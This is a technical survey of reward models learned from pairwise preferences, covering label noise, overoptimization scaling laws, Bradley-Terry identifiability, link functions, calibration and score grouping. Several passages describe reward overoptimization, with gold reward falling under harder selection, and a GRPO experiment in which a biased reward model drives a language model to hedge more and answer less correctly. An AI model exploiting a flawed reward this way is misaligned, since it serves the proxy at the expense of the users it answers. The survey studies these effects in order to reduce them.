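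Label errors that share a cause reduce accuracy much more than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on response length, in models trained with DPO. Flipping 40% of labels at random lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%, while flipping 10% according to length lowered it to 51.7%. Accuracy was slightly higher with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%, so the individual figures are noisy, but length-dependent flips lowered accuracy more than random ones at every flip rate.

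*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains a similar contrast in reinforcement learning on math problems. Each label contributes a small push to the network's weights. Over B problems, the correct parts of these pushes add up in proportion to B, while independent errors partly cancel and grow only as √B. A hundred times as much data therefore makes random errors ten times smaller relative to the correct part. Errors that push in the same direction grow as fast as the correct part, so more data doesn't reduce their relative size. Flipping up to 30% of labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers destroyed it. The experiments measured updates to a language model rather than a reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

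The error also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Close pairs carry the most information per comparison, since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. In Wu's smaller model, swapping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs reversed 40% of the model's preferences, compared with 23% for the most lopsided 30%. Real raters probably also make the most mistakes on close pairs.

### Reward models trained on perfect labels

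Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, always picking the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and used those models to select responses, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

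They measured how hard each method selected by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen responses depart from the original model's usual output. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward from best-of-n followed

gain = d(a − b d)

for constants a and b that depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. If the score were the true reward plus independent normal noise, with normally distributed rewards, harder selection would bring smaller and smaller gains but never a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data, where the score and the gold reward part ways.

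More data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one gave no improvement, but making one pass over four times as many did. Gao and colleagues found that the constants varied smoothly with reward model size, but they found no equally clean rule for the amount of data.

### A scaling law for comparison data

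Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias set out to supply that rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random share q of the pool suitable. A developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and can select only as hard as a KL divergence of K allows. The expected gain over the original language model is then at most

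s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

Each term inside the minimum is a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2qM suit a given prompt, and they contain no information about the rest. At best, the developer picks the best of those 2qM, and the highest of N normal draws is at most about s√(2 log N) above the mean. The other limit comes from an inequality that holds for every positive t:

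gain ≤ K/t + t s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

Suppose q is 1%. With 1,000 comparisons, the data limit is 2.5s, and best-of-56 is enough to reach it. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9s, and reaching it takes about best-of-5,400. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by 58%. The value of q is made up, but the limit grows slowly regardless of q.

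Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get near the ceiling by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair among them once. The resulting gain has the same form as the ceiling, with q√(2M) in place of 1 + 2qM. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2.

All of this, including the ceiling, holds whether labels are noiseless or drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. With noisy labels, the developer can approach the ceiling by ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win. Each of the √(2M) responses is compared with all the others, so the noise in its share of wins averages out as M grows, and the loss from picking the wrong response tends to zero. The noise scale β affects how many comparisons this takes and, through the ratio β/s, the constant in the guaranteed gain, but not how the gain grows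 with M and K.

The model covers only estimation error. Its score is the exact expected reward given the labels, so stronger selection can never lower the expected true reward. The gain levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. In the model, rewards are also independent across responses, so a network would have nothing to generalize from. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the law applies to trained reward models.

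Aouad and colleagues tested it with a larger version of Gao's experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and the researchers used them to train language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as reward models. The data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so more data also meant wider coverage. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

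For the 0.6-billion model with noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten training sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) form fitted the larger models nearly as well, explaining 98.9% and 97.2%. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a softer rule that favors high-scoring responses without always taking the top one.

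With Bradley-Terry labels, the fit was 95.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't report a fit with noisy labels for the largest model.

These results are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, and weaker evidence for the square-root curve. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model with noiseless labels. With noisy labels, it explained 95.4%, slightly more than the square-root curve's 95.1%. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, but the paired tests favor the square root for the two larger models with noiseless labels.

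Extra comparisons soon bring only small improvements. On the fitted square-root curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000.

The experiment measures how much selection can raise the reward, which is only an indirect measure of the error in the scores. The 70-billion-parameter model also defines the true reward, so none of its quirks can count as label errors. Human raters may share a bias toward long or confident answers that they would not endorse on reflection. A reward model trained on more of their comparisons would learn that bias more precisely.

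## What do comparisons leave undetermined about a reward score?

More comparisons shrink the error in a learned score gap, but no number of comparisons can determine some properties of the scores. If two different sets of scores both produce the same probability for each recorded verdict, the data give no reason to prefer either set.

### A constant for every prompt

Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer could shift each prompt's scores by a separate constant without changing the probability of any verdict. Suppose a reward model gives two pancake recipes scores of 3 and 1, and two explanations of inflation 0.5 and −1.5. The worse recipe then scores higher than the better explanation. Subtracting 4 from both recipe scores reverses that order, but either set of scores implies that raters prefer the better answer to each prompt 88% of the time. Training still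 produces particular scores, but these depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalizes.

Statisticians remove this freedom with an identifying constraint, a rule that picks one version of the scores. Wu and colleagues compare the two most common rules. A reference constraint sets one item's score to zero, and a sum constraint makes all the scores add up to zero. The choice doesn't affect the gaps between scores, but it changes how much error each score appears to have.

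Say that A, B and C are equally good responses to one prompt, and that raters compare A with B 400 times but B with C only 16 times. The standard error is 0.10 for the gap between A and B, and 0.50 for the gap between B and C. The standard errors of the individual scores are:

| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's score is 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B's score is 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scores add up to 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

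When C is the reference, its uncertainty spreads to the other two. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance, and they recommend it. The table matters for best-of-n analysis because it shows that the estimation error in a single score depends on the chosen constraint, while the error in the gap between two scores does not.

Comparing responses to different prompts would replace the per-prompt constants with a single constant for the whole dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tried this and found that it produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, which suggests that it came mostly from making the pairs less evenly matched. But their labels came from a gold reward model, which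 can score any response, while a person may not be able to say whether a pancake recipe is better than an explanation of inflation.

### Reward scale and rater noise

Comparisons determine only the ratio of a reward gap to the noise level β. A gap of 2 with β = 2 gives 73% agreement, and so does a gap of 1 with β = 1, so comparisons can't distinguish large differences judged by careless raters from small differences judged by careful ones. Setting β to 1 is therefore a convention, like setting a reference score to zero.

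Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in a longer version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the raters' ability and the variety of the responses always jointly affect label quality. Suppose the reward differences within pairs are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is β, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and if it is 2β, about 78%. A developer could get this improvement by finding raters who are half as noisy or pairs that differ twice as much, and the labels would look the same either way.

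Two developers can therefore start with the same responses and true rewards and end up with scores on different scales. If the first hires raters with β = 1 and the second hires raters with β = 0.5, the second developer's scores will be spread twice as wide.

### Responses that never lose

If raters unanimously prefer one of two responses, no finite score gap fits best. With many responses, a finite fit requires more than each response losing at least once. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique once a constraint is in place, exactly when every split of the responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. This fails if raters never compare the two groups, or if one group wins every time. For example, three good answers may each lose to another good answer, but if they win every comparison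 with the bad answers, the best-fitting gap between good and bad is still infinite.

A dataset in which each response appears only once fails Ford's condition completely. Sharing weights across responses helps, because similar responses get conflicting verdicts, but a network large enough to rank every training pair correctly has the same problem. It scores the preferred response higher in every pair, so each doubling of its scores lowers the loss on every pair.

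In practice, regularization (a penalty on large values) and early stopping keep the scores finite. Take a pair that the same response always wins, and add a penalty of (λ/2) × gap² to its average loss. The gap with the lowest total satisfies

σ(−gap) = λ × gap

This gives a gap of 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001, all from identical rater verdicts. Without a penalty, the gap from those same verdicts depends on how long training runs. If it starts at zero and grows at a rate of σ(−gap), which is the slope of the loss, it reaches 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000.

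Unanimous verdicts show which response is better, but not by how much. The noiseless labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, contained no direct information about the size of any gap in gold scores. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model choice by dividing each option's utility by a noise level. As that level goes to zero, the best option becomes certain to win, however small its lead. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) accordingly calls the utility function "immaterial" when all choices are deterministic.

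### The assumed link

The function that turns a reward difference into a probability is called the link, and the choice of a logistic link is an assumption too. (Even a known link leaves the shape of the noise open, as Yellott showed.) A developer who reads gaps back from win rates gets different answers with different links:

| Share preferring the better response | Gap with logistic link | Gap with normal link | Ratio | Normal gap, rescaled to match the first row |
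|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 | 5.03 |

Because the ratio varies with the probability, as Linacre found, no rescaling makes all the gaps agree.

Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a third link. With β = 1, raters then prefer the higher-reward option 71% of the time when the true difference is 1, and 93% of the time when it is 4. Ordinary training fits a logistic link to these rates and learns differences of 0.89 and 2.65, so the larger difference appears to be only three times the smaller one, rather than four.

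Comparisons contain some evidence about the link. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The logistic link predicts that C beats A about once in 360 comparisons, and the normal link about once in 2,000. Telling the two links apart this way would take thousands of judgments on a pair whose order is already obvious.

Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) showed when we can do without knowing the link. If a larger difference in reward always means a higher probability of winning, and A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, then B's reward lies halfway between the other two, whatever the link. With enough responses to choose from, one could find another whose reward lies halfway between those of A and B, then one halfway between that and A, and so on, to build an increasingly fine scale of reward.

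Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states Debreu's two conditions. One, the quadruple condition, is

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) if and only if P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. Rewards that enter only through differences must satisfy it, because r_a − r_b ≥ r_c − r_d can be rearranged to r_a − r_c ≥ r_b − r_d. The other condition, solvability, requires a rich set of options. If a beats b with a probability of at least π, and beats c with a probability of at most π, there must be some option that a beats with probability exactly π. When both conditions hold, as Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, sets out, the rewards are unique up to shift and scale, and the link is unique up to a matching stretch.

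Without a rich set of responses, the relative sizes of score gaps can depend on the link we choose. If we know only that A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the second gap is 2.7 times the first with a logistic link and 2.4 times with a normal one. A rich set is plausible, since a language model can write almost any number of responses. But the theorem also assumes exact probabilities, and a dataset with one verdict per pair is far from providing them.

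*Time will tell* (2018) shows that if choices depend on utility differences, response times can supply some of the information missing from comparisons. Given the choices and response times for x against z and for y against z, an analyst can predict the exact probability of choosing x over y without assuming a particular link function.

The quadruple condition may also fail. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, observe that Debreu's model and its relatives ignore how easy the options are to tell apart. Suppose A′ is a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone, say 98%, prefers A. If B is a completely different answer of about the same quality, raters might split 50–50 between A′ and B, and 52–48 between A and B. No set of rewards with a single link can fit all three numbers, because the 50–50 split implies that A′ and B have equal rewards, so A should beat B 98% of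 the time as well.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits, a large gap between two reward scores may not mean that people strongly prefer one response. It shows that they choose it consistently, which they may do over something they hardly care about, such as a spelling mistake. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) discuss attempts by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and others to derive utility differences from choice probabilities, and object that strength of preference appears nowhere in the axioms.

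### Which uses of a score depend on its scale?

None of this affects best-of-n with a single reward model, which picks the answer with the highest score. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which answer that is. Cubing the scores of the four blue-sky answers turns 1.5, 1.9, −0.3 and −2.1 into 3.4, 6.9, −0.03 and −9.3, and B still comes first. This holds even if the function differs for every prompt. For the same reason, no such function can correct the model's mistake of ranking B above A.

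Other uses are more fragile:

| Use of the scores | Add a constant for each prompt | Double the scores | Apply a curved increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one model | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Highest average of two models, after changing one of them | Same choice | Can change | Can change |
| Accept any answer above a fixed threshold | Can change | Can change | Can change |
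| Soft selection | Same probabilities | Changes | Changes |
| Score minus a fixed penalty | Same choice | Can change | Can change |

For example, suppose two reward models score answers X and Y, and the developer picks the answer with the higher average:

| | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | X |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Y |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | X |
| Model 2, doubled | 0.4 | 1.2 | Y |
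| Average after doubling | 0.7 | 0.8 | Y |

Doubling model 2's scores doesn't change its ranking, but it reverses the decision made by averaging the two models' scores. The doubling could come from raters who were half as noisy, or from longer training on pairs with unanimous verdicts. In the first case, giving model 2 more weight makes some sense because its labels were more reliable. In the second case it doesn't, and a developer can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before averaging is another convention, and it gives the models equal influence whether or not that is justified.

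A more cautious developer might judge each answer by the lower of its two scores. Then even adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer wins. With the original scores, Y wins by 0.4 to 0.2. Adding 1 to both of model 2's scores makes X win by 1.0 to 0.4.

Thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a system shows an answer only if it scores above 1 and otherwise passes the question to a person. With the scores from the earlier example, it would show the better pancake recipe (3) but not the better explanation of inflation (0.5). If we subtracted 4 from the recipe scores, it would show neither.

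Soft selection picks each response with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly it favors high scores. With T = 1, it picks answer B from the blue-sky example 56% of the time. Doubling the scores or halving the temperature would raise that to 68%, so a temperature chosen for one reward model may be wrong for another.

The scale of the scores also matters when a penalty is subtracted from them. Suppose B scores 0.4 more than A but is 100 words longer, and the developer subtracts 0.5 per 100 extra words. A then finishes ahead by 0.1. If the scores are doubled, B leads by 0.8 before the penalty and finishes ahead by 0.3. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and doubling the scores is equivalent to halving that penalty.

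### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is a sound but unnecessary way to train reward models. They first prove that, as comparisons accumulate, their network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones and its scores approach the true reward up to an additive constant. The network scores each response from a fixed list of numbers describing it. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of these numbers, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule, that very lopsided pairs are rare, and that training ends close to the best possible fit. The additive constant leaves the shift undetermined. The theorem doesn't settle the scale or the link either, because it absorbs the noise scale into the reward and assumes a logistic link.

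Convergence may also be extremely slow. With n comparisons and d numbers in each description, the main part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where k is larger for smoother rewards. If k = 4 and d = 1,000, ten times as many comparisons would reduce this part by only about 1%. The bound also contains a logarithmic factor that grows with n. Real reward models learn much faster than the bound implies, so the theorem can't be the main reason they work.

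Developers want a reward model to find good responses, and for that it only has to put them in the right order, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong. Sun and colleagues call this ordering requirement order consistency. It allows the score to be any increasing function of the true reward and doesn't require a logistic link. They assume only that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger.

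Their formal guarantee is that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels also agrees with nearly all the true orderings, but its conditions are strict. For one setting of its constants, guaranteeing about 86% correct orderings requires the model to match 99.9% of the labels and raters to be right at least 99.5% of the time on almost every pair. If raters are wrong on a third of pairs, no model could predict new labels that well. Even without this guarantee, a model that predicts the majority verdict on every pair has the right order if raters are right more often than not on every pair.

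Sun and colleagues' alternative trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, from that response alone. The score is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), of the predicted probability p.

For example, suppose that a third of the possible responses to a prompt have a true reward of 4, a third have 1 and a third have 0, with β = 1. They win 81%, 43% and 26% of the time against random opponents, so a perfect classifier would give them scores of 1.46, −0.30 and −1.03. The order is right, but the gap between the top two shrinks from 3 to 1.76 and the gap between the bottom two from 1 to 0.74. The scores would also change if the mix of opponents changed.

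Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models' responses to prompts from two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gold reward models supplied the labels, with added noise, and scored the responses that each trained model selected from 500 candidates per prompt. The classifiers generally selected better responses, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose toward 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

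This result is surprising because the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, so the Bradley-Terry loss was the correct model of the labels. It still did worse than a method that distorts the gaps, probably because that method learns better from a limited number of noisy comparisons. The choice of network can't explain the whole difference, because one of the classifiers used the same type of network as the Bradley-Terry model.

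Best-of-500 tests only the order of the scores, mostly near the top, so a model with badly distorted gaps isn't penalized. The results therefore support order consistency only for picking the best of several responses, the one use that needs nothing more than the order. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The gap between two responses' scores therefore determines how much their odds change. For this reason, *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* requires the learned reward to have a linear relationship with the true one. It adds that the best Bradley-Terry fit isn't always unique, so the DPO loss can have several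 minimizers, only one of which meets this requirement.

The gaps between scores matter even without a penalty, because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and an update that improves one answer may make another worse. Sun and colleagues say that order is sufficient in contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the system makes one choice per prompt. That is true if the system can choose the best response to each prompt separately. But an update to a language model might raise the true reward on one prompt from 0 to 2 and lower it on another from 0 to −3. The average falls by 0.5, so the update is harmful. If each reward is replaced with its exponential, which preserves the order, the scores go from 1 to 7.4 and from 1 to 0.05. The average then rises from 1 to 3.7, and training would favor the update.

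## Can a score gap be read as a probability of preference?

The Bradley-Terry rule turns any score gap into a probability. If a reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the rule implies that 88% of raters would prefer it. The model is calibrated if raters choose the higher-scoring answer in 88% of the cases where it predicts 88%, and likewise for other probabilities. The scale of the true reward is undetermined, but this doesn't affect the probability, which depends only on the reward difference divided by β. The score gap estimates this ratio.

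### Measuring calibration

A developer can check calibration by collecting new verdicts on pairs from outside the training data, sorting the pairs into bins by predicted probability, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the raters' choices. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 pairs:

| Predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response | Pairs | Average prediction | Share of raters who did | Difference |
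|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share in each bin against the average prediction. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model, like this one, fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

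ECE = 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.09

A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always predicting the average success rate. In the example, raters prefer the higher-scoring response 65% of the time overall. Predicting 65% for every pair would remove the calibration error, but the predictions would no longer distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

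The Brier score rewards predictions that distinguish evenly split pairs from pairs with a clear preference. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Suppose raters prefer the higher-scoring response 50% of the time in half of the pairs and 80% of the time in the other half. Always predicting 65% gives a Brier score of 0.228, while predicting 50% and 80% for the right pairs gives 0.205. Because raters disagree, even predicting the exact probabilities doesn't bring the score to zero.

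### Where miscalibration comes from

Many preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, and a large network can learn each verdict as if it were certain. If 73% of raters would prefer the better response in each pair, a second rater would agree with the first only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). But a network that memorizes the recorded verdicts and puts each winner 4 points ahead predicts 98% agreement.

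Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing chatbots, blame such overfitting partly on the loss, which treats all pairs alike however much the responses differ in quality. They subtract a margin M from the score gap inside the loss. The margin is larger when the network, used as a language model, finds the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. This improved preference rankings by 13% over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But it also changes what a gap means. M changes sign when the two responses trade places, so the best fit has

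gap − M = log(p / (1 − p))

With M = 1 and 73% agreement, the gap is 2, which someone unaware of the margin would read as 88%.

The fitted gap can also understate the average gap when raters have different tastes. Suppose β = 1 and A is better than B by 4 for half of the raters, while the other half find them equally good. The first group prefers A 98% of the time and the second 50%, so A wins 74% of all comparisons. A gap of 1.05 fits this win rate, well below the average gap of 2, which would imply 88%.

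A gap of 1.05 is perfectly calibrated for this one pair, but adding a third response can make calibration impossible. If C is worse than B by 4 for the first group and equal to it for the second, B beats C 74% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. But if A leads B by 1.05 and B leads C by 1.05, A must lead C by 2.10, which implies that A beats C 89% of the time. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores predict win rates of 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 81% for A over C. More data wouldn't help, because no single set of scores fits all three actual win rates.

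The score gap can have the opposite sign from the average reward difference. If 30% of raters find X better by 4 and 70% find Y better by 1, X is better by 0.5 on average but wins only 48% of comparisons.

Such splits seem to be common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyzes two datasets in which several people judged the same responses. Their judgments often fell into clusters or opposing camps, rather than deviating slightly from an average.

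The noise scale may also vary by prompt. Suppose raters are consistent about physics answers (β = 0.5) but not about poems (β = 2). A true reward difference of 1 produces 88% agreement on physics and 62% on poems. A network that had learned both noise scales would give the two pairs gaps of 2 and 0.5. If it gives both a gap of 1 instead, it predicts 73% for each. Average agreement across the two topics is 75%, so a reliability diagram that pools them equally shows an error of only 2 points, even though the predictions are off by 15 points for physics and 11 for poems.

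Calibration on one mix of pairs therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on another. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study this for language model judges that supply training labels. Calibrating a judge against human verdicts constrains only its average error among pairs with the same predicted probability. If the developer then has it judge only the most informative pairs, errors that used to cancel out may no longer cancel. Du and colleagues propose a way of choosing pairs that accounts for the judge's biases. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the estimated loss from using an imperfect learned reward was 29% lower with their method than with a similar one that ignored the biases when choosing pairs.

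### A test on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public test. Each question they used has four candidate answers, one of them correct. They used Luce's formula, with exp(score) as each answer's strength, to turn a model's four scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Their appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, probably by mistake, since scores can be negative. They pooled the predictions from five categories of questions and calculated the ECE with ten bins.

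Models with a low calibration error also tended to be accurate, though the correlation was strong rather than perfect. It was strongest for questions about safety and about whether an answer addresses the question, and weakest for math and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in these last two tasks can ruin the whole answer, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

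This test measures whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, not how well it predicts the split among raters. If only 70% of raters would recognize the correct answer, a model that gave that answer a 70% probability would look underconfident. Because one answer in four is correct, a model that gave every answer a 25% probability would have an ECE of zero.

Luce's formula also assumes more than the pairwise rule does. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on the top choice don't imply each other. In one of their examples, all six rankings of three items are equally likely, but the model gives a probability of 1/3 to one ranking, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair. However, it gives the item in the middle of both favored rankings a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3.

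In another experiment, Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, using 602 sets of film ratings and 170 survey responses about German political parties. The classifiers' pairwise probabilities were well calibrated. But when the researchers converted them into one strength per item, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, the probabilities implied by those strengths were poorly calibrated. The datasets are small and don't involve chatbots, but the result fits the example of raters with different tastes, where no single set of scores could match the win rates.

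### What a single temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. It divides every score gap by the same number T, chosen to make held-out verdicts as probable as possible. In the table at the start of this section, T = 2 would change the average predictions to about 0.53, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.83, and reduce the ECE from 0.09 to about 0.01.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* reports a more extreme case. Its models read two machine-learning programs and predict which will score higher when run. They compare the programs side by side instead of scoring each alone, but temperature scaling works the same way. One, a general-purpose decision model called Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 89% on 12,438 test pairs but was right on only 54.5% of them, for an ECE of 0.345. The researchers used 250 other pairs to fit a temperature of 12.29, which turns an 89%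 prediction into 54% and lowered the ECE to 0.025.

Accuracy stayed at 54.5% because dividing by T doesn't change which program the model favors. The average loss fell from 1.525 to 0.685, only slightly better than the 0.693 from always predicting a 50% chance.

The researchers also trained a version of the same model, called ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs from an existing collection of programs, labeled by which program in each pair had scored higher when run. Its ECE was 0.025 without scaling, the same as Kev-9B's after scaling, but it was right on 79.4% of pairs. It was more than 90% confident on 38% of pairs and right on 95% of those. The rescaled Kev-9B was never more than 60% confident. It was still underconfident on the 23% of pairs where its confidence was highest, since it was right on 63.5% of them.

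A single temperature also can't correct errors that vary by prompt. In the example of physics and poems, the best single temperature would raise both predictions from 73% to 75%, which is still 13 points too low for physics and 13 points too high for poems. Separate temperatures would work, but the developer would need to know which prompts have noisier verdicts and collect enough data on each kind.

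### Equally good answers with different scores

Two equally good answers should get similar scores, but reward models often put them far apart. *Discretizing Reward Models* calls this oversensitivity. It proposes two measures, with a tolerance ε below which a score gap counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

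One example uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3. It gives Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83% and its specificity is only 25%.

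Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 18 between Djokovic and Farah implies that only one rater in 66 million would prefer Farah. The paper argues that people's average preferences between equally useful answers should usually be equal, and that any remaining preference reflects personal context or bias. This is debatable, since some raters may prefer the more famous name. If 60% did, the calibrated gap would be 0.4. Whether the model should learn that gap depends on whether the developer wants to predict raters' preferences or measure usefulness, but a gap of 18 is too large for either purpose.

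Even a model that always ranks better answers higher can be oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and each score is the quality plus an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A better answer then always scores higher, but equally good answers practically never tie. Counting scores within ε of each other as tied raises specificity to ε(2 − ε) but lowers discriminative ability between neighboring levels to 1 − ε²/2. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Rounding each score to the nearest whole number would make both measures perfect.

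Nobody knows the levels for a real reward model, so the researchers estimate which scores belong together. They run the model four times on each response, using dropout to randomly switch off 2% of its internal units each time, and calculate each score's standard deviation from the results. Assuming normal distributions, they calculate the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, and form groups in which this probability exceeds a minimum for every pair. Each response's new score is the rank of its group.

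For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and the minimum probability to 80%. If each score had a standard deviation of 2, answers with scores of −1.3 and −1.7 could share a group, but answers with scores of −1.3 and −19.3 could not. Dropout measures how much a score varies with small changes in the network, so it doesn't detect errors that remain the same under those changes. They also chose Δ and the minimum probability using only 13 hand-labeled prompts.

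They tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 that has questions with several correct answers:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after grouping | Specificity, before and after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 97.4% | 42.4%, 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 96.0% | 45.2%, 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0%, 82.6% | 41.4%, 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 85.4% | 35.4%, 56.0% |

Specificity rose for every model, but the share of questions on which every correct answer outscored every incorrect one fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM.

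The intended use is reinforcement learning, where small score differences between equally good answers can add up. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt, so it reinforces the highest-scoring one even if all are equally good. To test this, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of them, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the two were equally correct, and the label favored the one with hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and its answers became less correct. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and kept the answers correct.

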